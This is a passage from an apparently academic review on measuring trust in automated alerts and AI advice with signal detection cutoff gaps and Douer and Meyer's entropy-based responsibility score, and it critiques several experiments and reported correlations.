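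Even if c really shifts and the person isn't copying, the amount of evidence they demand may not have changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in how things look can affect the bias measure and leave d' unchanged. If a red light made every part look half a standard deviation longer, both bell curves would move up by the same amount and the inspector would reject more parts of both kinds. The estimated cutoff would fall by 0.5, as if the inspector had decided to be stricter.

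### What separates the strategies

The gap measures how much the light influences an inspector's answers, whether or not the inspector moves a cutoff. If the answers depended only on the part, both colours would give the same hit and false alarm rates, apart from chance, so a reliable gap means that the light influenced the answers. For a given inspector, the gap grows steadily as the inspector moves a cutoff further or copies the light more often. The size of the gap alone therefore cannot show which strategy the inspector used.

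Adding more trials of the same kind would not help much, because a yes-or-no task yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that when people sometimes stop paying attention and guess, two numbers are too few to estimate their sensitivity, their cutoff, how often they lapse and how they guess when they do. The same problem arises when an inspector copies the light, since they also answer without regard to the part.

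The remedy is to record how strong the evidence was on each trial, as Bartlett and McCarley also suggest. In the inspection task, the evidence is the part's length, and comparing the curves fitted to length under red and green can distinguish the strategies. Hardly anyone would reject a part two standard deviations shorter than the midpoint unaided. An inspector whose cutoff under red is −0.7 will accept nearly all such parts despite the red light, while an inspector who copies the light half the time will reject half of them.

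A moving cutoff shifts the curve sideways, whereas copying compresses it vertically, so that under red it never falls below 50%, however short the part, and under green it never rises above 50%, however long. If a person does both, the lowest point of the red curve gives the rate of copying, and the sideways shift gives the movement of the cutoff.

Measuring the lowest point requires very short parts that come with a red light, and a good system rarely shows a red light for such parts. To detect copying, researchers would have to add easy cases that the system gets wrong, while keeping its overall accuracy at the level they told participants to expect.

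## Why the same shift can reflect different degrees of trust

Even if the fitted curves show that an inspector uses different cutoffs under red and green rather than copying the light, the size of the gap between the cutoffs does not reveal how much the inspector trusts the light. The gap can differ between people who have the same opinion of a system, and it can be the same for people whose opinions differ.

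### Correcting for ability

With the weaker system, the ideal gap is 1.6 for an inspector with a d' of 1 and 0.7 for one with a d' of 2.3, although both give the light the right weight. Under Douer and Meyer's rule, the first inspector trusts the light more than twice as much as the second.

Multiplying the gap by d'_H removes the effect of ability and gives the weight of the light in log-odds, the scale of ln(β). An ideal user's weight on this scale equals the system's own log-odds ratio, so dividing by that ratio shows how much of the warranted weight the person gives:

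normalised weight = (cutoff gap × d'_H) / ln[h(1 − f) / ((1 − h)f)]

This is Meyer and Kuchar's ratio of the actual shift to the optimal shift, rewritten in terms of cutoffs. A value of 1 again means that a person gives the system as much weight as it warrants. The table applies the ratio to four inspectors who use the weaker system, which has a log-odds ratio of 1.6.

| Inspector's d' | Cutoff gap | Weight in log-odds | Normalised weight |
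|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The last two inspectors have identical gaps, but one gives the light too little weight and the other too much.

Calculating the normalised weight requires a good estimate of d'_H, because an estimate that is 20% too high makes the weight 20% too high. In the digit experiment, the students improved enough with practice that a normalised weight would change by over 40%. The estimate should also come from unaided trials, since copying lowers d' within each colour. For the inspector who copies the better system half the time, the normalised weight is 0.36 with the unaided d' and 0.22 with the d' lowered by copying.

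The normalised weight is also unsuitable for very poor systems. It is undefined for a useless warning, whose log-odds ratio is zero, and for a nearly useless one it can be large when little is at stake. For people who keep responding to non-valid warnings, it is better to report the weight in log-odds, without dividing it by the warning's log-odds ratio.

### Confidence in one's own eye

The correction uses the inspector's real sensitivity, but inspectors set their cutoffs by the sensitivity they believe they have. Take two inspectors with a d' of 1 who use the better system. The first judges their own ability correctly but thinks the light is right 73% of the time, when it is right 87.5% of the time. The second knows how accurate the light is but thinks the two bell curves are twice as far apart as they are. Both end up with a gap of about 1.9 and a normalised weight of 0.5, but only the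 first underrates the light. A third inspector with no mistaken beliefs could reach the same gap through the general conservatism that people show even without a system.

Researchers cannot separate these cases from the answers alone, so they have to ask people what they think. Wiczorek and Meyer did so with the 80 students in their 2019 bar-sorting experiment. Half used a system that was right 90% of the time (d' = 2.6), and half used one that was right 70% of the time (d' = 1.05). All the students got feedback during training, but only 20 of the 40 in each half were also told after every scored trial whether they were right.

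Students used a five-point scale to rate their confidence in their own decisions after the unaided block and their trust in the system after training with it. Their average d' without the system was 1.79. The table's figures for an ideal user are calculated from the students' average ability.

| | 90% system | 70% system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after training | 3.35 | 2.53 |
| Aided d' with feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |
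| Aided d' without feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Aided d' of an ideal user | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the idea that people use a system when they trust it more than themselves, and otherwise work alone. Students' average confidence in themselves was 3.48, not significantly different from their trust in the 90% system, although that system was far more accurate than they were. They trusted the 70% system clearly less than themselves, yet they used it anyway and did worse than they had alone. Copying it on about a quarter of the trials would produce a loss of that size. Trust after training correlated with reliance at r = 0.31 but not significantly with compliance, and confidence correlated with neither. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that overconfidence is probably not the main reason people underuse good systems.

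That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The idea they tested is that people switch between relying on the system and relying on themselves, but a person who shifts a cutoff should give some weight even to a system less accurate than they are. An ideal user would have gained from the 70% system, so students' use of it does not show that self-confidence is unrelated to how far they shifted. Confidence was also measured with a single question, and a study of 80 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more often than not. The correlation of 0.31 pools the two systems, so it might only reflect that students rated the better system higher and relied on it more.

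Feedback increased both compliance and reliance (F(1,76) = 16.46, p < .001) but had no significant effect on trust ratings. It also did not work by making students less sure of themselves, since those who received it were more confident in their aided decisions. A five-point question could miss a small change in trust, but the students' cutoffs clearly moved without a matching change in their trust ratings.

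Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork, feeling that they should contribute something themselves and also accept some of the system's help, whatever its quality. This would make the shift too small with a good system and too large with a poor one, so neither shift would be a good measure of trust.

Self-confidence does seem to matter when people can choose whether to switch automation on. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. But that choice is much more all-or-nothing than shifting a cutoff.

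### Following an alarm because the odds favour it

An inspector could give the light its full weight by working out the odds, without having any particular attitude towards it. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether people's beliefs about an alarm's accuracy affect their responses directly or through trust.

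In one experiment, 56 people ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked containers whose contents might be faulty. Participants decided whether to press "repair" and had no way to check the alarm. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. After 100 practice containers, participants estimated how many right and wrong diagnoses they had seen, which gave their perceived PPV. They also marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line.

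Perceived reliability correlated with the response rate at r = 0.65. Trust correlated with perceived reliability at only 0.30 and with the response rate at 0.35, and a mediation analysis found no indirect effect of perceived reliability on the response rate through trust. Based on these three correlations, the indirect effect would account for about 0.05 of the 0.65.

People's responses partly fit a calculation of which choice would earn more points. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so pressing "repair" after an alarm was the better choice only if more than half of the alarms were correct. The response rate rose sharply between the 50% and 70% groups and was over 90% in the top two. But in the lower groups it roughly matched perceived reliability, even though someone maximising their score would have ignored nearly every alarm. Ignoring alarms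 also left more time for a second task that earned points, which gave people another reason to respond less even if they trusted the system just as much.

Trust ratings were lowest in the 50% group, whose alarms were wrong half the time. Even people whose alarms were wrong nine times out of ten reported more trust. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how predictable the alarms were. If so, the analysis shows that predictability did not drive behaviour, which is a weaker result than showing that trust did not.

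Whether trust predicts behaviour also depends on what we call trust. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Wiegmann and colleagues treated people's estimates of an aid's reliability as a measure of subjective trust. By that definition, trust predicted behaviour rather well in the plant experiment.

The experiment measured response rates. Participants had no evidence of their own about the containers, so they had no cutoff to move, and the result applies to the cutoff gap only by analogy. Wiczorek and Manzey cite a 2009 study by Bustamante that also found little sign that trust mediates between a system's reliability and people's use of it, while Patton cites three studies in which it did. A person can shift a cutoff by calculation alone, but nobody has shown that people usually do this.

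### When the system and the user make the same mistakes

The normalised weight assumes that the system's errors are independent of the inspector's, given the true state of the part. If both tend to err on the same parts, the ideal shift becomes either larger or smaller.

Suppose the system's camera takes a blurred picture of the same length that the inspector sees clearly. The light then gives the inspector no new information, and the ideal gap is zero. An inspector with a d' of 2.3 who treated the weaker system as an independent second opinion would have a gap of 0.7 and a normalised weight of 1, but would give the light too much weight.

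Now suppose the inspector has the blurred view and the system has the clear one. A red light means that the clear view favoured rejecting the part, and nothing in the blurred view could overturn that, so the best inspector always follows the light. For an inspector with a d' of 1 and the better system, the ideal gap would then be infinite instead of 3.9.

Partial overlap has milder effects. If the inspector and the system both have a d' of 1, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5 among defective parts and among intact ones, the ideal gap falls from 1.6 to 1.2. An inspector who used exactly this gap would have a normalised weight of about 0.74 and would seem to distrust the light.

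*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook the overlap between an AI's advice and what they already know. In one example, a doctor does not realise that an AI recommendation already takes a test result into account, and so counts the result twice. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information it gives the person, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. When the overlap is small, advice helps even people who treat it as independent. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse. When the overlap is large, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with advice.

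This result is theoretical and assumes, based on earlier experiments, that people neglect the overlap. If they do, a normalised weight of 1 would show only that someone weighs the system as if it were independent, not that their trust is well judged.

In an online study with 901 participants, *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that people rated decision aids as more accurate and useful when the aids made human-like errors. People were also more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment from these aids, even though aids with different errors improved accuracy slightly more. The aids with different errors also fell further short of the improvement they could have produced. Two equally accurate systems could therefore produce different shifts because one makes more human-like errors.

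### What people say and what they do with AI advice

Research on AI advice now often measures trust and behaviour separately. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on "appropriate reliance", which means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. All 22 used objective measures, and 20 also collected subjective ones. By this standard, the cutoff gap is incomplete even as a measure of behaviour, because it shows how much alerts influence a person's decisions on average but not whether the person overrules the alerts that are wrong.

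Patton collected correlations between stated trust and behaviour from earlier studies of automation and found a weighted average of 0.15, with individual values from −0.23 to 0.71. Some of these came from as few as six people. Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the correlation as quite low in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, but their review overlaps too much with Patton's to count as separate evidence.

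Newer studies of AI advice report somewhat higher figures. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a questionnaire on 146 people whose first decision about how urgently to seek care differed from the AI's. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in how far dermatologists relied on AI advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research.

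| Task | Behaviour | Correlation with stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation studies (average) | Use, compliance or reliance | 0.15 |
| Alarms in a simulated plant | Share of alarms acted on | 0.35 |
| Sorting bars with a cue | Reliance, from cutoffs | 0.31 |
| AI health advice | Changing one's decision towards the advice | 0.35 |
| AI advice to dermatologists | Reliance on the advice | 0.24 |
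| AI fact-checking | Share of verdicts used | 0.425 |

Squaring these correlations shows that about 2% to 18% of the variance in behaviour is associated with stated trust. Only the bar-sorting study measured cutoffs. The correlation also depends on the questionnaire. For the same behaviour in the health study, it was 0.35 with one trust scale, 0.24 with an older one, and 0.07 with a scale of people's general propensity to trust.

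The highest figure, 0.425, is hard to reconcile with other results from the same study. Warren and colleagues split their participants into three groups that saw different explanations, and they report a negative correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts in every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups differed a great deal, but the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or use. The three values average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the underlying evidence. The three values may therefore belong to that analysis, in which case 0.425 could still be right.

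Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also reports 0.425, but it reprints the same experiment with the same 208 people, so it adds no new evidence. The thesis uses the term "subjective reliance" for what Warren and colleagues call trust, although the questionnaire is identical.

Trust and behaviour also respond differently when a system's reliability changes. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on the system. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, dependence rose and fell with reliability while trust ratings did not change. Trust ratings responded more than dependence in the first study and less in the second, so no fixed conversion from behaviour to trust would fit both.

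In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, despite having received feedback. Anyone who inferred their opinion of the assistant from their behaviour would have thought it much higher than it was.

### What the gap may be called

One defence of the cutoff gap is that safety depends on behaviour. A high trust rating does not prevent an accident if the operator ignores a correct alarm, and the people who rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 were not protected by their low opinion of it. Patton also notes that how much people depend on automation often predicts how well they perform. On this view, a designer can measure and correct the shift without asking how people feel about the system. The feedback in Wiczorek and Meyer's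 experiment did roughly that for the better system.

This is a good reason to measure the gap, but it doesn't justify calling the gap trust. Trust in Lee and See's sense is an expectation about the system, and it matters when someone wants to change the behaviour or predict it in new conditions. In the earlier example, both inspectors have a normalised weight of 0.5, but one underrates the light while the other knows its accuracy and overrates their own eye. Telling them how accurate the light is could help the first inspector but not the second, who might benefit from better information about their own ability. A designer who called both gaps "low trust" would have no reason to treat them differently.

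The gap is best described as the alert's influence on a person's answers. Patton's term "dependence", which covers both compliance and reliance, also fits. After correction for ability, the gap measures the weight a person gives the system relative to the weight it warrants, as long as the person and the system make independent errors. "Demonstrated trust", a term from Raees and Papangelis's review, is acceptable if researchers make clear that it refers only to behaviour.

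Researchers would at least have to ask participants about their trust in the system, and check that the answers agree with the cutoffs, before calling the gap "trust" in Lee and See's sense. In the six questions of their first experiment, Douer and Meyer asked participants how well the system could tell good parts from bad, how well they could do so themselves, and how much they had used the system's indications, but not whether they trusted it.

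## Measured responsibility and what the cutoffs do to it

Besides the cutoff gap, Douer and Meyer measure how much of the decision-making remains the person's own. They built this measure for debates about keeping a human "in the loop" of automated systems, and their main example was a weapon that finds targets but needs an operator's approval to engage them. An extreme case is an operator in an isolated room who authorises fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator takes part in every decision, but anyone who knew when the light came on would know exactly what the operator did.

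### Uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer

The measure depends on how predictable a person's answers are, which information theory expresses as entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before one learns it, in bits. If an inspector rejects a share p of the parts, the entropy of their answers, X, is

H(X) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an inspector rejects half the parts, their answers have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers, because someone predicting the next answer could do no better than guess. If they reject one part in ten, "Accept" is a fairly safe prediction and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If they accept every part, the entropy is 0.

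Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about the inspector's decision, X, that remains once one knows the colour of the light, Y. Suppose half the lights are red, and the inspector rejects 80% of the parts under red and 20% under green. The inspector rejects half the parts overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. But someone who sees the light can predict the decision correctly 80% of the time under either colour, so H(X|Y) is 0.72 bits.

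Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as the share of uncertainty that remains:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

This inspector's responsibility is 0.72. The score is 0 if the light determines every answer, as it does for the operator in the isolated room, and 1 if knowing the light doesn't help to predict the answers at all. One can also compute H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four combinations of light and answer. (Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper prints H(X) instead of H(Y) in this formula, but their 2020 paper has it right.)

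### From cutoffs to a score

Suppose an inspector with a d' of 1 uses the better system, whose d' is 2.3, with cutoffs of −1 under red and 1 under green. If 40% of 10,000 parts are defective, the hit and false alarm rates give these totals:

| Light | Rejected | Accepted | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3,785 | 465 | 4,250 |
| Green | 505 | 5,245 | 5,750 |

The inspector rejects 89% of parts under a red light, which leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty, and 9% under a green light, which leaves 0.43 bits. The average, weighted by how often each light appears, is 0.46 bits. The inspector rejects 43% of all parts, so H(X) is 0.99 bits and the responsibility is about 0.47.

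The next table repeats the calculation for the ideal cutoffs and for an inspector who ignores the light.

| Cutoffs | Gap | Rejected under red | Rejected under green | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.95 and 1.95 | 3.9 | 98% | 1% | 0.12 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 89% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Both 0 | 0 | 62% | 34% | 0.94 |

With this system, inspectors with a wider gap between their cutoffs have less measured responsibility. They follow the light more often, so the light predicts more of their answers.

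Douer and Meyer call the 0.12 in the top row theoretical responsibility. It comes from an ideal user's cutoffs, so a designer can calculate it before anyone has used the system. Measured responsibility comes from a real person's answers. Douer and Meyer also ask people how much they think they contributed, for example by having them rate how far they agree that they relied more on the system than on their own ability. These ratings give a third value, subjective responsibility.

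Theoretical and measured responsibility both assume that the person's habits are stable. If those habits are still changing, Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly to see whether it settles.

### Wide gaps with high scores

A wide gap does not reliably indicate low responsibility across different systems. The alarm-prone system from Douer and Meyer's second experiment also has a d' of 2.3, but it shows red for 99.6% of defective parts and 65% of intact ones. The optimal gap for an inspector with a d' of 1 is 5.0, wider than the 3.9 for the better system. Yet the ideal user's responsibility is 0.73, six times as high as with the better system.

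Nearly all of that gap comes from the green light, which is almost never wrong and so raises the ideal cutoff to about 4.6. But green appears on only 21% of the parts. On the other 79%, the light is red and the chance of a defect is about 51%, so the inspector still has to judge the length. The ideal cutoff for these parts is −0.4, and the inspector rejects about 65% of them, so the inspector's decision is hard to predict even when the light is known to be red.

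Moving a cutoff also has little effect on responsibility once the cutoff is far enough out. If the inspector used a cutoff of 2.5 under green instead of 4.6, the gap would shrink from 5.0 to 2.9, but responsibility would rise by less than 0.01 because hardly any part is long enough to pass either cutoff. Douer and Meyer call the gap misleading for this system because it gives the two lights equal weight, however often each appears.

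The two measures can also diverge when the person and the system stay the same. If only 1% of the parts are defective, the optimal gap with the better system is still 3.9, but the ideal user's responsibility rises from 0.12 to 0.75. This inspector rejects only about seven parts in 10,000, all of them under a red light. Even under red they accept more than 99% of the parts, so the colour does little to predict which few they will reject. But the score of 0.75 is a share of very little uncertainty, because the inspector accepts nearly every part and H(X) is less than 0.01 bits.

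Responsibility can also vary while the gap stays the same. Evenly matched pairs all have nearly the same optimal gap, but in an example with 20% signals, Douer and Meyer calculated a theoretical responsibility of 60% to 80% for pairs of poor detectors and 40% to 60% for pairs of good ones.

### Users who ignore the light

In the earlier table, the inspector who ignored the light scored 0.94 instead of 1. The light had no effect on the inspector's answers, but it still helped predict them, because both the light and the answers depended on whether the part was defective. The more accurate the light and the inspector both are, the more often they agree.

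The next table gives several users' scores when 40% of the parts are defective. The users who judge the parts themselves keep their cutoff at the midpoint.

| User | System's d' | Cutoff gap | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the light, d' of 1 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Ignores the light, d' of 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Ignores the light, d' of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Flips a coin for every part | 2.3 | 0 | 1 |
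| Always does the opposite of the light | 2.3 | −∞ | 0 |
| Accepts every part | 2.3 | Undefined | Undefined |

The third inspector never looked at the light, yet has a responsibility of only 0.27. The coin flipper gets the highest possible score despite contributing nothing of value. A user who always does the opposite of the light gets the same score as one who always obeys it, since the light predicts the answers perfectly in both cases. For someone who accepts every part, both entropies are zero, so the score would be zero divided by zero.

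A person who ignores the system can still give answers that statistically depend on its output, because both tend to be correct. Douer and Meyer overlook this in one of their proofs. They argue that a person who is far more sensitive than the system ignores it, so their answers become independent of it and responsibility approaches 1. The limit is 1 only if the system itself becomes useless. An inspector who never made a mistake would have a measured responsibility of only 0.55 with the better system, since the light would still predict most of their correct answers.

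The cutoff gap avoids this problem because it compares how often the inspector rejects defective parts under red and under green, and does the same separately for intact parts. The entropy ratio compares all the parts under red with all the parts under green. More of the parts under red are defective, so a competent inspector will reject more of them even if the light is hidden.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) similarly shows that mutual information, the uncertainty that two variables share, can be above zero when neither affects the other, because a third variable affects both. The responsibility score is one minus the ratio of the mutual information between light and answer to H(X), so it can fall below one even when the light doesn't affect the answer, because the true state of the part affects both.

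Calculating the score separately for defective and intact parts would give the inspectors who ignore the light a score of 1, but Janzing and colleagues show that this kind of correction can fail too. If the system were perfect, the light would add nothing to what the true state revealed, so the corrected score would show no influence even on someone who followed the light blindly. Their own measure is based on what would happen if an intervention disrupted the connection between the two variables. In the inspection task, an experimenter could approximate this by sometimes choosing the colour at random, though participants who noticed might stop trusting the light.

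Leaving out the true state has practical advantages, however. A manager could calculate the score from a log of alerts and responses, even if nobody learned which alerts were right. The score can also be calculated without bell curves or a correction for extreme rates, so someone who always follows the light scores 0. It doesn't matter that the alarm-prone system almost never shows green for a defective part, because the calculation doesn't separate those parts from the rest. Small samples lower the score slightly, since some answers will match the light by chance, but someone who answered by flipping a coin would average nearly 0.99 over 50 parts.

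### Contribution and blame

Douer and Meyer describe the score as the person's "unique" contribution, and taking that word literally explains many of the odd results. The inspector with a d' of 2.3 who ignores an equally good light works entirely independently, but the work is partly redundant because the factory would get the same answer on 78% of the parts if it let the light decide instead. The coin flipper's answers are worthless, but they are unique because the light doesn't predict them.

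Read this way, the score reasonably measures how unpredictable a person's answers are from the system's output. It doesn't measure how good the answers are or how strongly the system influenced them. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) builds a related ratio for AI-assisted writing, but counts the information that the finished text shares with the human's input.

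Douer and Meyer measure what they call causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish it from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person must answer for, and from legal and moral responsibility. An older model they discuss defines causal responsibility quite differently from their score. It sets an agent's responsibility for an outcome at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made the agent's action decisive. The inspector's click always decides what happens to the part, so N is 0 and the inspector is fully responsible, whatever the light showed. Douer and Meyer reject this model for their purpose because it is deterministic and applies to one known outcome, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain ones.

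A case from an Israeli cheese factory shows how far a low responsibility score can be from people's judgments of blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that tells an operator that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. About one alert in 4,000 is false. If the operator starts cleaning after a false alert, detergent ruins the remaining milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking the container means leaving the control room for 15 minutes and climbing a ladder, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty.

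Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, an alert means a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Checking then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, while starting the cleaning has an expected cost of 11. The ideal operator therefore always obeys the alert, and their responsibility is zero.

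The researchers then described an accident to five employees. An operator had obeyed a false alert while the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, was out of the room. The factory lost about 2,000 litres of milk. Of the five, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility because the alerts were so reliable. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

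Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. That may be right, but there was only one person from each job. The supervisor and managers also gave as their reason that the operator should have called the shift supervisor, which the calculation does not address. The model allows only two responses, cleaning the container or climbing up to look, so a score of zero doesn't show that the operator was blameless for not calling.

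Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that assign more blame to whoever contributed more. In the arrangement they analyse, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. If the AI wrongly decides a case itself, they hold the AI and the designer of the handover rule responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake, because they think a responsible AI should still have considered asking for help. Blame here depends on what each party ought to have done, which cannot be determined by counting lights and answers.

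### Judging a single past decision

Accident investigators usually want to judge one decision. Entropy cannot do this because it describes a distribution of answers, and a single event provides only one alert and one response. Douer and Meyer (2023) address this problem in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive resigned. But fraud warnings are often false, so ignoring this one may have been sensible at the time.

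They propose two measures for single events. The first is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability of a signal: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's evidence alone, and one that combines both correctly. The nearer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger their share:

share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)]

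D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that do not overlap.

In a worked example, 20% of cases are signals, the system has a d' of 2 and the person has a d' of 1.5. The system reports a signal, but the person's evidence points strongly to noise, at 1.5 standard deviations below the noise average. The system's report alone implies a 72% chance of a signal, and the person's evidence alone implies 1%. Together they imply 8%, so the person's share of responsibility is 79%, even though the system is the better detector on average.

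The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was. It compares the expected value of that action with the expected value of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action − value of best action)

In the example, a right answer earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. With an 8% chance of a signal, the expected value is 7.6 points for answering "noise" and −8.4 for answering "signal". The person answers "noise", which scores 1 because it is the best choice. The case turns out to be a signal and the person loses 20 points, but the decision was still fully reasonable given what they knew.

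These measures address the main objection to using an average score after an accident because they use the evidence from the event itself, but they have other weaknesses. The 79% is calculated as if the person combined the evidence correctly, so someone who never looked at their own evidence would get the same share. Reasonableness also depends on the units of the payoffs. In the example, answering "signal" scores almost zero, but if every payoff were divided by ten, the same answer would score 0.20. An investigator who counted a bank's losses in millions of dollars could therefore judge a decision more leniently than one who counted them in thousands.

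## Two experiments that compared the cutoff gap with responsibility

Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with the inspection task and calculated both the cutoff gap and the responsibility score from the same clicks. The two measures mostly agreed, but they seemed to disagree sharply for one alarm-prone system. Douer and Meyer treat that case as a reason to prefer the responsibility score.

### The first experiment

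Sixty students at Tel Aviv University participated, 48 of them from the engineering faculty. Half did the harder version of the task (d' of 1) and half did the easier one (d' of 2.3). Everyone used both the weaker and the better system, and half of each group used the better system first. The results come from the second 50 parts with each system.

Each student received 40 shekels, about $12, and could win another 100 in a draw that favoured high scorers. Students were told that their job was to compare two systems a factory was thinking of buying. The instructions said the systems might differ in accuracy, but students had to learn from the feedback how accurate each one was.

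| Inspector's d' | System's d' | Observed gap | Optimal gap | Normalised weight | Measured responsibility | Theoretical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 77% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 46% | 12% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 85% | 87% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 60% | 47% |

The normalised weights are calculated from the published averages. Here each weight is the observed gap divided by the optimal gap, assuming that each inspector's d' was the value the experiment was designed to give.

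When the less skilled inspectors used the better system, they gave the light only about half the weight they should have, the lowest share of the four. Their gap was still the widest, at 2.0, so by the raw gap they trusted the light most. The narrowest gap, 0.7, was exactly the right size.

Students also rated how well each system could tell good parts from bad, on a scale from 1 to 7. The better system averaged 5.4 and the weaker one 3.9, and the students' own skill did not significantly affect these ratings. Although both groups rated the better system similarly, the skilled group had a gap of 1.1 and the less skilled group a gap of 2.0. The order is reversed in log-odds, where the skilled group gave the light a weight of 2.5 and the less skilled group 2.0.

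Measured responsibility fell when the system was better (F(1,56) = 122.84) and rose when the inspector was better (F(1,56) = 9.60), as the theory predicts. It was 8 points higher than predicted in the first row of the table, 34 higher in the second, 2 lower in the third and 13 higher in the fourth. These differences rank the four pairings in the same order as the normalised weight does. So in this experiment, any misuse of the light that showed up in measured responsibility would also have shown up in the corrected gap.

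Neither measure fully reflected how well the inspectors performed. The skilled inspectors with the weaker system had an ideal average gap and nearly ideal responsibility, yet their aided d' was only 2.1, below the 2.3 they should have reached by ignoring the light. Some may have moved their cutoffs too far and others too little, which would cancel out in the average, or they may have seen the lengths less precisely than the design assumed. The less skilled inspectors with the better system reached 2.0 and would have done better by copying the system.

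### Overconfidence explains only part of the shortfall

Douer and Meyer conclude that the less skilled students overestimated their own ability. In the abstract of the published version (2021), they add that a bias existed only when people with poor ability used a superior system. But the skilled students also gave the better system just 65% of the weight it deserved, so "only" is too strong.

Overconfidence could produce a gap of 2.0 in a student with a d' of 1 who knew how accurate the better system was. The student would have to believe that their own d' was about 1.95, which would make them right 84% of the time alone instead of 69%. Feedback would not have corrected this large mistake, because students never worked without a light. They were right about 84% of the time with the better system, and they may have credited some of that success to their own ability.

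But the same students used both systems, and someone who overrates their own ability by a given factor should shrink the gap by the same proportion with each. Instead, the normalised weight was about a third lower with the better system than with the weaker one, at 0.51 versus 0.75 in the less skilled group and 0.65 versus 1.0 in the skilled group. The students' ratings of their own ability after using each system also did not differ significantly.

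Overconfidence may therefore explain why the less skilled students did worse than the skilled ones with each system, but it doesn't explain why both groups did worse with the better system. The students may have underrated that system or been generally reluctant to move their cutoffs far. Part of the drop may also come from the corrections for extreme rates, which shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones.

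The results for less skilled inspectors do seem reliable. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) repeated those two conditions with 30 new students, each watched by another student. The gap was 1.1 and responsibility was 81% with the weaker system, compared with 1.8 and 49% with the better one.

The 2022 paper also gives the average hit and false alarm rates under each light, which allow a rough check for copying:

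| System | Light | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Red | 71% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Weaker | Green | 40% | 16% | 0.74 |
| Better | Red | 85% | 62% | 0.73 |
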